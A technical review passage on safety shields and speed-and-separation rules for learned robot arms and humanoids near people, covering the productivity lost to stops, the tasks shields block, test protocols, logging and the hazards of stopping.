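A developer can train the policy to handle interventions instead of choosing a gentler shield. This is straightforward in reinforcement learning because the shield can run during training, as in Thumm and Althoff's 2022 experiment, so the training data includes the states that follow a stop. The next goal was to train a policy that triggers fewer stops.

The obvious way to reduce stops is to penalize the policy for each one. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the penalty hard to tune. With a simple simulated robot, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy neglect the task to avoid the shield. They proposed two ways of changing an action before it leads to a stop. Both check the entire action in advance, together with the braking motion that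 would follow it. If the combined motion would enter space that a person could reach, "proactive replacement" tries random alternatives until one passes, while "proactive projection" looks for a reachable point nearby, usually by shortening the motion.

Thumm and colleagues tested replacement and projection with a simulated six-joint arm that had to reach a goal next to recorded human movements. With the shield alone, the trained policy triggered a stop in 2.5% of its steps. Adding either method reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement didn't reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. Constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the number of stops and adjusts the penalty automatically, produced no useful policy. They also ran the policies on a real arm near a person, but only as a video demonstration.

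A policy that learns from demonstrations doesn't practise in this way, so the demonstrations have to supply the missing experience. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) teach avoidance directly in *LIBERO-Safety*. A person specifies a few key gripper positions for each task, and a planner generates many collision-free motions through them. This took 1.8 minutes of human effort per task, compared with 7.4 for steering the robot by hand. The 19,664 demonstrations include motions around simulated human hands that hold objects, some of them moving. Cui and colleagues found that varied training data led to safer motions, but the policies still often failed their tasks. The results in *CarryOn* showed that such training can't replace a shield.

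Huang and colleagues divide the work differently. In their method, InteR-VLA, a barrier filter is responsible for safety, and the demonstrations only have to keep the policy competent after the filter has pushed the arm aside. They therefore show the robot several ways of doing the same task. If a fraction $\beta$ of the demonstrations follows such varied paths, with a distribution of states $p_\nu$, the training data as a whole have the distribution

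$$p' = (1 - \beta)\, p_0 + \beta\, p_\nu$$

Let $D(q, r) = \int |q(s) - r(s)|\, ds$ measure how much two distributions differ. By the triangle inequality,

$$D(p', p_S) \le (1 - \beta)\, D(p_0, p_S) + \beta\, D(p_\nu, p_S)$$

If the varied demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to the states that occur with the filter, adding them brings the training data closer to those states. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because $p_S$ depends on the policy, the filter and the obstacles. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that the robot completes more tasks, which has to be tested by experiment.

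Huang and colleagues ran one on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. A stationary obstacle blocked the direct path in every run, and no people took part. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one kind. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task without a collision, for π0.5 and another vision-language-action model, GR00T N1.5.

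| Additional demonstrations, all with the filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Varied paths without an obstacle in the way | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Paths around an obstacle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Without the filter, the policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the obstacle in every run, so a shield that only brakes would most likely have stopped the arm in front of the obstacle every time. Steering can also reduce task completion. Despite the collisions, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge runs and 45% of the drawer runs without the filter, but only 5% of each with it. GR00T's completion rate fell only on the drawer task, from 70% to 40%.

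The gain comes more from the variety of the data than from the amount. With the same number of demonstrations, success rose as the demonstrator went from using one way around the obstacle to two and then three. Even with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, the two kinds of varied data gave success rates of 0.50 and 0.60 on the sponge task. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A π0.5 policy closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs after training on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary demonstrations with the drawer.

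The filter was still necessary. When Huang and colleagues switched it off, the policies trained on varied demonstrations avoided familiar obstacles in 65% to 80% of runs and unfamiliar ones in only 35% to 50%.

It is unclear whether this works beside people. The demonstrator could show every sensible way around a box because the box stayed still. A hand can come from any side and change direction while the arm is halfway around it, so the filter may push the arm into many more positions than 150 demonstrations can cover. The filter in these experiments also guarded only the gripper. With a person at the table, it would have to guard the elbow and forearm too, and each added constraint can cause the filter to push the arm off its path.

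## How much work is lost to stops and slow-downs

A shield slows the work even when it doesn't confuse the policy. In most experiments that measure this delay, the robot follows a fixed path instead of a learned policy. The delay is then easy to calculate because the researchers know how long the path takes without a shield.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose a job should take 30 s, but a person working nearby stretches it to 40 s. The simplest measure is the task time, 40 s. An average task time hides the variation between runs. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) points out that slow-downs near people make cycle times hard to estimate, which makes jobs harder to schedule. A station that always takes 40 s is easier to plan around than one that takes 30 s or 60 s depending on who is nearby.

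Another measure is the share of the planned path that the robot completes in the time an unshielded robot would need for all of it. In the example, this is 75%. The measure covers both stops and slow-downs, but it doesn't show whether the robot succeeded at its task. A shield can also make a learned policy fail more often. If the robot keeps 90% of its speed but the shield makes the policy fail one in five tasks it would otherwise complete, the robot finishes 72% as many tasks as it would without the shield (0.9 × 0.8).

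Researchers define idle time differently. In *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) define it as the percentage of the task time in which the robot practically stands still. Suppose a task takes 40 s, including a 10 s delay. Idle time is then 25% if the robot stops for those 10 s, but 0% if the delay comes only from slowing down. Pereira and colleagues subtract the planned duration of the completed movements from their actual duration, which gives 10 s in both cases.

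The number of stops per hour doesn't show how long each stop lasts. In a simulation by Scalera and colleagues, an arm made random motions planned to take 10 s while a simulated person walked around it at 1.6 m/s. With a large fixed safety zone, the arm took 29.2 s and stopped three times per run, which is about 370 stops per hour. With zones that changed size as the arm moved, it took only 12.1 s but stopped 5.9 times on average, which is about 1,760 stops per hour. The fixed zone was therefore much worse for productivity, despite causing far fewer stops.

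### The same recordings under seven rules

The broadest comparison comes from *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the paper that introduced SARA shield. Six people each did five tasks for three minutes while the robot stood still. They stacked blocks at marked positions, built towers of eight blocks, solved a puzzle, drove in screws with an Allen key, and assembled parts of a modular robot. For each safety rule, Thumm and colleagues then replayed these 30 recordings next to a simulated arm that moved between two places at the outer edges of the table, as in a pick-and-place job.

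The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the share of the path completed with a blunt tool. The third column converts the mean into the time needed for the whole path, relative to an unshielded robot.

| Rule | Path completed | Time for the same path | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% ± 10.7 | 15 times as long | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% ± 8.5 | 2.6 times | No |
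| Brake at the last safe moment | 59.2% ± 19.7 | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% ± 13.8 | 1.6 times | No |
| Limit the speed according to effective mass | 83.4% ± 3.4 | 1.2 times | No |
| SARA shield, assuming that every contact could clamp | 82.3% ± 13.1 | 1.2 times | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% ± 6.3 | 1.1 times | Yes |

"Provably safe" here depends on the assumptions described earlier. The two rules with a 0.25 m/s limit don't qualify because that speed isn't safe for every tool and arm, and the rule based on effective mass doesn't qualify because it assumes the person stands still.

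Among the provably safe rules, allowing slow contact instead of requiring a stop raises the share from 59.2% to 82.3%. Distinguishing free from clamped contact adds another 10 percentage points. SARA shield did almost as well with sharp tools, at 92.5%, because most of the possible contacts left the body part free to move away.

The 6.8% for the fixed zone reflects the tasks more than the rule. All five tasks took place in the robot's workspace, so the person was within 1.17 m of the base nearly all the time. An engineer would be unlikely to choose a fixed zone for work at a shared table. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the robot must have hardly moved in many of the trials.

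The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published p-values of around $10^{-11}$ suggest. SARA shield beat the effective-mass rule in all but one trial and the other rules in every trial, but the test treats every trial, with each type of tool, as a separate observation, although the data come from only six people. If two rules were equally good, a given one would come out ahead for all six people by chance 1 time in 64. The differences between the rules are large enough that the order is probably right for these tasks, but data from six people can't show how much the figures would vary across a workforce. The spread in the results for the constant speed limit is also puzzling, because that rule ignores the person and should give about the same result in every trial.

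A recorded person can't react to the robot, for example by drawing back when the arm approaches or waiting for it to pass before reaching in. Thumm and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for two of the rules on a real arm, with a person doing the same tasks beside it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path and braking at the last safe moment completed 55.9%, both close to the simulated results. The arm barely slowed between the two ends of the table with SARA shield, but often stopped completely under the other rule. They still simulated the unshielded run used for comparison, because running the real arm without a shield would have been dangerous.

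In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), an older experiment on a different arm, allowing slow contact also worked better than stopping. The best-performing rule let the robot run at full speed until a body part came too close, then slowed it down. It stopped the robot only when the person's head came within a set distance.

### Zones that change with the robot's motion

Scalera's group has measured how much time a robot saves by continuously calculating its stopping distance. *Application of dynamically scaled safety zones based on the ISO/TS 15066:2016* (Scalera and Vidoni, 2020) tested an early version of this method and reported that a collaborative sorting task took significantly less time with it than with fixed zones.

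The 26.5% reduction in task time that Bajrami and colleagues cite comes from a single example run on a real arm in the 2022 study. A motion planned for 30 s took 37.80 s with the new method, 51.45 s with the group's earlier method and 96.31 s with a fixed zone. The new method therefore took 26.5% less time than the earlier method and 60.8% less than the fixed zone. Bajrami and colleagues describe the study's sensing as idealised, but Scalera and colleagues ran the experiment with an ordinary depth camera that tracked one person in a laboratory.

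A larger experiment followed. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, had 27 people walk back and forth along a line on the floor, repeatedly entering the robot's workspace. The robot again had 30 s of planned motion. The three rules differ mainly in how they calculate the stopping time:

- The optimised rule finds the fastest stop that the motors allow, and counts only the robot's speed towards the person.
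- The list rule tries a few preset stopping times and takes the shortest one that the motors can manage.
- The fixed rule always assumes the longest stop.

| Average per run | Optimised | List | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.17 s | 0.20 s | 0.40 s |
| Radius of the safety zone around each link | 0.47 m | 0.62 m | 1.75 m |
| Task time | 35.5 s | 42.5 s | 90.4 s |
| Share of time standing still | 15.8% | 21.8% | 65.0% |
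| Person and robot both active while the person is in the workspace | 79.8% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Stops | 7.3 | 16.3 | 20.1 |

The optimised rule cut task time by 61% compared with the fixed rule, and the list rule cut it by 53%. The optimised rule took 16.5% less time than the list rule, and 17.3% less in another test, in which people walked around the robot's table. Both savings are well below the 26.5% from the single run, which was probably a favourable case.

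The test around the table also shows that standstill time can understate the time lost. With the list rule, the task took 55.4 s, a loss of 25.4 s, but the robot stood still for only about 20 s. Most of the other 5 s presumably went into braking and speeding up again, since the robot stopped about 36 times in each run.

Scalera and colleagues told the participants to walk at a constant pace and ignore the robot, so they reacted to it no more than recorded people would. Their movements also differ from bench work, because a person who walks in and out leaves the robot free to move every few seconds, while someone driving in screws may keep a hand in the same place for a minute.

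Savings compared with a fixed zone also depend on the zone's size, and a very large zone makes any alternative look good. In this experiment, the zone extended 1.75 m around each robot link, more than twice the arm's reach. Thumm and colleagues used a zone that extended 1.17 m from the robot's base, and Pereira and colleagues added 0.372 m to a box around the space the robot used.

### Three days beside a robot

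Pereira and colleagues tested the braking loop against their much tighter fixed zone with 28 people who had little or no experience with robots. Fifteen worked beside a robot with the braking loop and 13 beside one with the fixed zone. Each person assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle at a table outside the robot's workspace and had to walk in to fetch the pieces, one at a time, from the robot's base. Meanwhile, the arm moved out and back at one of three places, chosen at random, at up to 0.43 m/s. Everyone did four rounds on each of three days, because people may react differently once they are used to a robot.

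Over all 12 rounds, the robot lost a median of 36.2 s per round with the braking loop, 36% less than the 56.6 s it lost with the fixed zone. The reduction was nearly the same on the first day (38%) and the third (37%).

The median round lasted 137.4 s with the braking loop and 128.5 s with the fixed zone, so the robot did useful work for roughly 74% of the time with the braking loop and 56% with the fixed zone. By this estimate, it completed about a third more movements per minute with the braking loop. The 36% figure does not measure this increase in work.

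Some of the gain came from people adapting to the robot. One participant who worked beside the robot running the braking loop said that when the arm moved to one side, they tried to take pieces from the other. This helps a robot that reacts to actual distances, but a robot with a fixed zone stops wherever in the zone the person reaches. Replayed recordings don't capture this adaptation, so they may underestimate the benefit of the braking loop.

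The difference in how long people took to do the puzzle was not statistically significant. But times varied widely from person to person and the groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a 10% slow-down. If working beside a more active robot did slow people down that much, it would offset part of the robot's gain in the pair's combined output.

People also answered questions about how safe they felt. After one round, the two groups gave similar answers. After 12 rounds, both groups felt safer than at the start, but the fixed-zone group felt safer than the braking-loop group. Pereira and colleagues suggest this may be because the robot with the fixed zone stopped earlier and further away. Six of the 15 people with the braking loop said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 with the fixed zone. Most participants felt safer when the robot waited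 for them, and only one in each group found the waiting annoying.

So some of the time engineers count as lost may make people more comfortable. Thumm and colleagues' comparison of rules leaves this out, because they measured only the arm's progress. SARA shield lets the arm keep moving where it might touch somebody, and a worker may dislike this even if the contact would be harmless.

The participants were 22 to 30 years old and had no job at stake. The robot couldn't clamp them, and they could hear it move because its drives were loud. One participant said they would have been more careful with a faster robot or a sharp tool.

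All of these experiments used light arms. Heavier robots take longer to stop, and Scalera and colleagues expect the choice of stopping method to matter more for them. But the advantage of slow contact would shrink, because a heavier arm has to move more slowly to stay within the same energy limit.

### When people are seldom near

The ranking of the rules depends on how often somebody is close to the robot. Suppose people are near it for a fraction $p$ of the time, and the robot then completes a share $e$ of its planned motion. If the robot runs at full speed the rest of the time, it completes

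$$1 - p\,(1 - e)$$

overall. The constant speed limit is an exception, since it slows the robot even when nobody is there. The table applies this to the results from Thumm and colleagues, treating their participants as always near.

| Rule | Someone always near | Half the time | 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zone | 6.8% | 53.4% | 95.3% |
| Constant 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Brake at the last safe moment | 59.2% | 79.6% | 98.0% |
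| Reduced-speed zone | 64.5% | 82.3% | 98.2% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 96.3% | 99.6% |

The fixed zone is more productive than the constant speed limit when people are near less than about two thirds of the time. When they are near 5% of the time, it is only 4 percentage points behind SARA shield. It also needs only a safety-rated laser scanner, while SARA shield has to track the person's body. If false alarms from the tracking system stopped the robot a little over 4% of the time, the fixed zone would be just as productive.

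The formula leaves out passers-by, so with a large fixed zone a cell beside a busy aisle would lose more than the table suggests.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory trial that gives an idea of the loss in a cell people visit only occasionally. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on a production line for electric motors, using learned controllers for the difficult steps and fixed programs for the rest. The robot had no fence around it. It stopped if anything entered its work area, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something entered a band 0.3 to 0.6 m wide around the table. An operator came roughly every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors.

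Without interruptions, the robot needed 159 s per motor. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting stoppages for faults such as a jammed solder feeder. That is 172 s each, or 8% more. The robot lost about 24 minutes, roughly one minute per visit. It would have lost some of this time under any rule, because it has to wait while somebody changes the parts in its work area.

Kim and colleagues first tried a hand-written detection rule, but it mistook clutter for obstacles and stopped the robot too often. They replaced it with a neural network that predicts which parts of the space are occupied. They describe this monitor as a research prototype, and it has no safety certificate.

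The robot was slower than an experienced worker, who needed 141 s for the same job. But the operator no longer had to solder, and could instead run another machine and test finished motors. Kim and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time per motor for the whole stage from 319 s to between 160 and 176 s. The upper figure includes a 10% margin for scheduling, just enough to cover the 8% the robot lost during the trial.

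## Tasks that shields block and policies they keep off real robots

A shield that keeps a robot away from people can make a task impossible if the task requires a person to be there, however good the policy is. A robot that takes a cup from somebody's hand, for example, can't wait for that person to leave. The factory robot that Kim and colleagues tested could wait, so it lost only about a minute each time somebody came to change the parts.

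### When the goal lies inside the forbidden gap

With SaRA's body model, speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot from taking a small object from a person's fingertips. The model puts a ball with a radius of 20.5 cm around the wrist, and the sensing delay adds 2 cm even when the robot is barely moving, so no moving part of the gripper may come within 22.5 cm of the wrist. If a person holds out a small block between their fingertips, 17 cm from the wrist, the gripper always stops at least 5.5 cm short of it. It could still grasp the far end of a long ruler, because that end is more than 22.5 cm from the wrist.

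Feeding is harder because a moving fork has to stop about 22 cm in front of the mouth. The ball around the head has a radius of 30 cm, and the lips are roughly 10 cm from its centre. To dress somebody, a robot has to pull a sleeve along the whole arm, a few centimetres from the skin, but the arm's capsule alone has a radius of 10 cm. A tighter body model would allow some handovers but not feeding, because the fork has to end up inside the mouth.

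The person can sometimes do the last part of the task. Separation monitoring permits contact with a stationary robot, so the robot can hold out a cup, stop, and let the person take it. Handing the cup back doesn't work as well, because the gripper's fingers have to close next to the person's hand. Feeding is also difficult, because people who need a feeding robot may be unable to lean forward to reach a stationary fork.

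In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) presented eight simulated tasks for training policies by reinforcement learning next to a moving person, with a shield built in. By default, the shield stopped the robot before any contact, which they found "too restrictive" for handovers. They kept this mode for six of the tasks, including lifting an object together with the person and stacking objects in turn. For the two handover tasks, one from robot to person and one from person to robot, they added a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s before any possible contact.

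At 5 mm/s, the gripper in the example would need 11 seconds for the last 5.5 cm. The limit was also far lower than necessary. An arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg has only about 0.00005 J of kinetic energy at that speed. For a handover task, Römer and colleagues later allowed 0.014 J if the robot could clamp the hand and 0.265 J if it couldn't. The same arm could then move at about 8 and 35 cm/s, respectively. For feeding, they allowed only 0.001 J, in case the fork hit an eye. That limits the arm to about 2 cm/s, which is slow but usable for the last few centimetres.

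Slow contact doesn't help when the task needs force. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Peiros et al., 2026) trains a policy to roll an injured person from their front onto their back without twisting the spine. The policy's peak force averaged 227 N, about the weight of a 23 kg object. A constant push of 172 N completed only 3% of the rolls, so a much lower force limit would rule out the task. A constant push of 360 N completed 80% of them, but never within the safety limits for the spine. A shield for this task would have to monitor how far the spine twists, which distance and energy limits don't measure.

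Many shields for vision-language-action models are also built only to keep the arm away from something. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* states that its filter covers only objects the task doesn't involve, and that tasks requiring contact with the hazard need a different kind of constraint.

### What a shielded test measures

A shield also makes it harder to tell how safe a policy is. Suppose two policies each complete 80 of 100 tasks beside a person, and the robot never touches anyone. The shield intervenes in 5 of the first policy's runs and 75 of the second's. Their success rates and contact counts are the same, but the second policy depends much more on the shield. That dependence could lead to an injury if the shield later fails or an engineer installs the policy on a robot with a weaker shield.

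The number of interventions can at least put an upper limit on the danger. Until the shield first steps in, a run with the shield is the same as a run without it. If the shield's guarantee holds, a run with no intervention would also have been free of harmful contact without the shield. Therefore

$$P(\text{harmful contact without shield}) \le P(\text{at least one intervention with shield})$$

In the example, the estimated limit is 5% for the first policy and 75% for the second, but the true rates could be far lower. A conservative shield stops the arm while it is still well away from the person, so the test can't show whether the policy would have turned aside a moment later. The inequality also depends on people behaving the same way with and without the shield, and on the shield passing on commands unchanged when it doesn't step in.

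That last assumption often fails. In the simulation by Römer and colleagues, braking itself hardly lowered the success rate. Yet the policy completed 91% of tasks with its original controller and only 70% with PACS installed and its braking switched off. They think most of the loss came from small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. Anyone who compared only the original policy with the shielded one would have attributed this loss to braking.

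### Running without the shield

Switching the shield off would show how it affects the task, but would leave the person unprotected. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* considered this unsafe and simulated the unshielded run instead. This works well for the paper's arm because it followed a fixed path, which an unshielded run would follow at full speed. It's much harder with a learned policy, because the next motion depends on what the cameras record, which depends on where the arm and the person have moved. The simulation would also have to reproduce the images and the person's reactions.

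Römer and colleagues ran their policies on the real arm with the filter off. The robot violated the safety limits in 56% of time steps on average, and at least once in every run. The share was 67% in the sorting task, 32% and 41% for the two policies in the handover task, and 85% in the feeding task, where a printed face replaced the person. With the filter on, there were no violations. The policies completed about 80% of tasks with or without the filter, so the violations could not be detected from the success rate alone.

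In the sorting task, a time step counts as a violation if the arm is moving and the person could reach it before it stops, even if they never do, so the 56% is not a collision rate. Two colleagues working at one table would break this rule constantly. The figure shows that these policies, trained on demonstrations without a shield, don't keep the required distance or speed by themselves. It doesn't measure how often they would have hurt somebody, and the study doesn't report how often the unshielded arm touched the person.

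Other groups switch the shield off only around objects, as in *CarryOn* and the multi-link study described earlier. *WAtcher* (2026) did this on a larger scale, with an arm whose learned policy could knock over a bottle in its path, push a cup off the table or approach too low. Without protection, the hazard occurred in 43 of 60 runs. Such tests give a proper baseline and risk only damage to objects, but they don't reproduce human movements such as reaching for the block the robot is about to pick up.

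### Stand-ins for people

Replayed movements are the most common substitute, and they have a particular problem with handovers. If the robot is late, the recorded person carries on regardless and puts the object down or withdraws the hand. Thumm and colleagues therefore let the replay wait. When the recording reaches a marked moment $t_I$, such as the hand being held out, the replay time stops advancing and swings gently around that moment:

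$$t_A = t_I + \sum_i v_i \sin\big((t - t_I)\,\omega_i\big)$$

Here $t$ is the real time, and the program picks the amplitudes $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ at random at the start of each run. The hand drifts back and forth along its recorded path, as a waiting person's hand does, until the robot has taken the object. In HandoverSim, an earlier simulator, the hand stays still once it has presented the object.

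Even so, the simulated person waits forever and never shifts their grip to help the robot, and each task has only 8 to 15 recordings.

Römer and colleagues used a printed face with an open mouth for dozens of feeding runs to avoid risking an injury. The face is a good test of whether the fork goes in and comes out again, but it doesn't cough, turn away or bite down on the fork. They tried the shielded robot with a real person only as a demonstration.

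Mannequins work well for testing what a robot decides to do. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in safety, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The researchers used a soft mannequin as the baby, a power strip disconnected from the mains and an unlit cigarette. On a real arm, a policy trained only on safe tasks completed 89% of the safe handovers to the mannequin and 82% of the dangerous ones. After they added training examples in which the robot turned back, it completed none of the dangerous handovers and 83% of the safe ones.

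A test with a mannequin can show that a robot will offer someone a knife, but not how a child would grab it. Mannequins are even less suitable for testing robots that handle a person's body. Williams and colleagues point out that most human-shaped dummies lack realistic weight, softness and joints, and that no single dummy can represent the variety of human bodies.

For tests with real people, researchers often add a supervisor. *HAZARDARENA* used a mannequin in place of a person, but still had someone watch every trial with an emergency stop within reach. Supervisors react slowly. If one needs 0.4 s to notice the danger and press the button, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 20 cm before it starts to brake. The supervisor also acts as a second shield, so their stops distort the results in the same way and belong in the log.

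Another option is to replace the policy. *SHIELD* (2025) tested a safety filter on a walking humanoid near people. "For safety reasons", a user with a joystick either steered the robot straight at people or left it standing until somebody came too close. This is a demanding test of the filter, because few policies would aim at people so persistently, but without a learned task it can't show whether the robot would still get any work done. *FAITH* (2026) also used a humanoid, with boxes marking the region it had to avoid. The researchers describe the hardware runs as qualitative and collected no statistics on safety or harm from them.

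### Policies that stay in simulation

Williams and colleagues tested the rolling policy on five digital bodies scaled to the measurements of real people, but never on a person or a dummy. They ran it 100 times on each body. It completed the roll in 85.3% of runs, and in 70.2% it did so while staying within the safety limits. They write that use with people "would first require formal safety guarantees".

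Their simulation leaves out much of what a real test would involve. The policy chooses two places on the body and applies forces there directly, so there is no robot arm that could slip or run out of strength. The simulated person is limp and never tenses a muscle. The researchers set the main safety limit themselves, at 10° of spinal twist, because the medical literature doesn't define an acceptable amount. A formal guarantee would therefore need a medically established limit and a model of how a stranger's spine responds to being pushed.

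Nobody has built a shield for this task, so a shield can't be what keeps this policy off real robots. There is little direct evidence of shields preventing hardware tests, and none of these studies reports that a distance limit made a planned trial impossible. There may be more cases than the literature suggests, because researchers rarely publish papers about trials that never took place. But the published reasons for keeping policies away from people are mostly a lack of safety guarantees rather than guarantees that were too strict.

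The closest case comes from the factory trial. Kim and colleagues first tried to train the cable-insertion and soldering policies by reinforcement learning on the real robot. They gave up partly because safe exploration was difficult and somebody had to keep stepping in. For soldering, they mention the iron's delicate tip as a particular problem. They switched to learning from demonstrations, which needed about 20 minutes of data for inserting cables and 4 minutes for soldering. They mainly describe a worry about damaging the equipment, and they don't say that the safety monitor hindered the training.

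Researchers also avoid the problem by gathering training data without a robot near anyone. For *RHINO*, Chen and colleagues recorded two people dining or doing office work together, with one playing the role the robot would later take. This is cheaper than recording with a robot, but they still had to steer the real robot by hand to teach it precise tasks such as picking up a can.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction*, trained a handover policy without using a robot. They turned a few photographs of a person holding an object into a realistic 3D scene and moved a virtual camera through it as if it were mounted on a gripper. They discarded every grasp that came too close to the hand, and kept the camera a minimum distance from both hand and object on the way to a point 30 cm from the grasp. They then used the policy for handovers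 with real people. The distance limits applied only to the training examples, so they make a close approach less likely but can't prevent one.

### A sensible order of tests

Each kind of test can answer a question that the next one would make dangerous or expensive to ask. A reasonable order is:

1. **Simulation with recorded people.** Run the policy with and without the shield from the same starting positions. This gives a first estimate of how often the policy relies on the shield.
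2. **The real robot with nobody near.** Compare the original controller with the shield installed but inactive. Any loss at this stage comes from the installation, as it did with PACS.
3. **Objects and dummies.** Run with and without the shield around things that may break, and include layouts with no hazard in order to count false alarms.
4. **A virtual person.** Feed recorded body positions to the shield while the real arm works at an empty table. Even with the shield off, the arm can only pass through the place where a body would have been.
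5. **Real people, with the shield on.** Start at low speed, with a supervisor at the emergency stop.

The fourth step fills a gap between the simulated baseline and the unshielded runs with people. It needs little extra equipment, since a shield that accepts body positions from a sensor can also accept them from a file. The robot's cameras record an empty table, so the test shows where the policy moves the robot when nobody is in view, but not whether it would avoid a person the cameras could see.

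If people must still be present for unshielded runs, something other than the shield has to protect them. An independent speed limit in the motor controller could do so if it is low enough for the arm and its tool to touch any body part harmlessly. The results would then apply only to that speed.

### What to record

The commands that the shield refused are the most useful addition to an ordinary test log. *HAZARDARENA* includes a model that judges whether an action is dangerous, and each judgement is logged with the task, time step, decision, risk score and a short reason. A distance-based shield should also store the refused motion, the robot's joint angles and speeds, the person's measured position, and the pair of capsules that triggered the stop.

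With these data, an engineer can later simulate the rest of the blocked motion alongside the person's recorded movement and check whether the robot would have hit the person. This separates unnecessary stops from ones that prevented a collision. For Römer and colleagues' policy, the simulation could cover only about half a second, the length of one action chunk, because the policy would then have needed a new camera image.

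The results of *WAtcher* show why false alarms belong in the report. Each safeguard ran in 60 layouts with a hazard and 60 control layouts without one:

| Safeguard | Hazard occurred | False alarm in control layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 of 60 | – |
| Depth check | 19 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Guard adapted with real data only | 23 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Guard adapted with simulated data only | 25 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
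| Full guard | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

A safeguard that never let the robot move would score a perfect 0 in the middle column, but the right-hand column and the number of completed tasks would show the problem. In the layouts with a hazard, the robot completed 18 of 60 tasks without a safeguard and 44 with the full guard.

Evaluations also have to report the share of runs that the robot completed without a violation, because a robot can avoid violations without finishing its task. With the shield in *CarryOn*, OpenVLA-OFT had a violation rate of 17.2%, but it completed only 14.8% of episodes without a violation. In the remaining 68%, it committed no violation but didn't finish the task.

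The ranking of two shields can depend on which measure a report uses. In one condition of the multi-link study, the obstacle moved 30 cm away during the run. Another filter, OSCBF, completed more tasks than the multi-link filter (69.9% compared with 64.6%) but also had more collisions (31.7% compared with 22.4%). The multi-link filter completed more tasks without a collision (56.4% compared with 53.5%).

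A policy's failure to complete a harmful task is weak evidence that it is safe. *HAZARDARENA* divides each run into three stages, in which the robot approaches the object, reaches a point where the harm is about to happen, and completes the action. When told to push a metal object into a power socket in simulation, the policy NORA completed the action in 34% of runs, slightly less often than another policy, VLA-Adapter, at 36%. But NORA reached the point just before harm in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter. NORA's lower completion rate was mostly due to clumsiness at the last step, which further training could correct.

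Finally, researchers must state which runs they count. The multi-link study includes episodes in which the shield never became active, so a detector that misses the obstacle lowers the score. *HAZARDARENA* leaves out simulated runs that fail to start or run out of time, and reports how many it dropped. A shield evaluation should not leave out a run in which the robot waits for a person until time runs out, because that would hide a task the shield kept the robot from finishing. The report should count that run as a failure and state how long the robot stood still, how often it stopped and how much of the time somebody was within reach.

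## When stopping is itself dangerous

Every protective stop relies on the assumption that a robot is harmless once it has halted, and so does the proof behind the braking loop. This is usually true of an arm bolted to a table. If the power fails, springs close the brakes in its joints, which hold the arm in place without electricity or software. But a humanoid that loses power while walking falls over, and even a fixed arm can do harm at rest if it has trapped somebody's hand or is holding something hot.

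### Trapped hands and held loads

Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table and compresses the tissue by 2 mm before it stops. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the arm keeps pushing with 150 N, roughly the weight of 15 kg, until somebody moves it. A shield that only brakes along the planned path can't free the hand, because it never reverses the arm along that path, and the trapped person may not be strong enough to push the arm away against its brakes. The arm could back up a few centimetres along the same path, but that takes power after the stop. A colleague trying to help may also have reached into the space behind the arm, so the retreat needs checking like any other motion.

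No single default is safe for every load. A suction gripper drops its load when the pump loses power, which is dangerous if it is holding a car battery above someone's feet. A spring-loaded gripper avoids this by keeping its grip, but it could then hold a hot pan against someone's arm. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, wants automation teams to define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to run. With a learned policy, the right exit state depends on what the robot has picked up, which a shield that only measures distances cannot detect.

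### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped.

A category 0 stop makes a walking humanoid fall. Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, is about 1.75 m tall and weighs about 65 kg. If a robot of that size topples like a rigid rod, it releases about 560 J, and its head reaches the floor at 7 m/s. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but the limit for blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 J.

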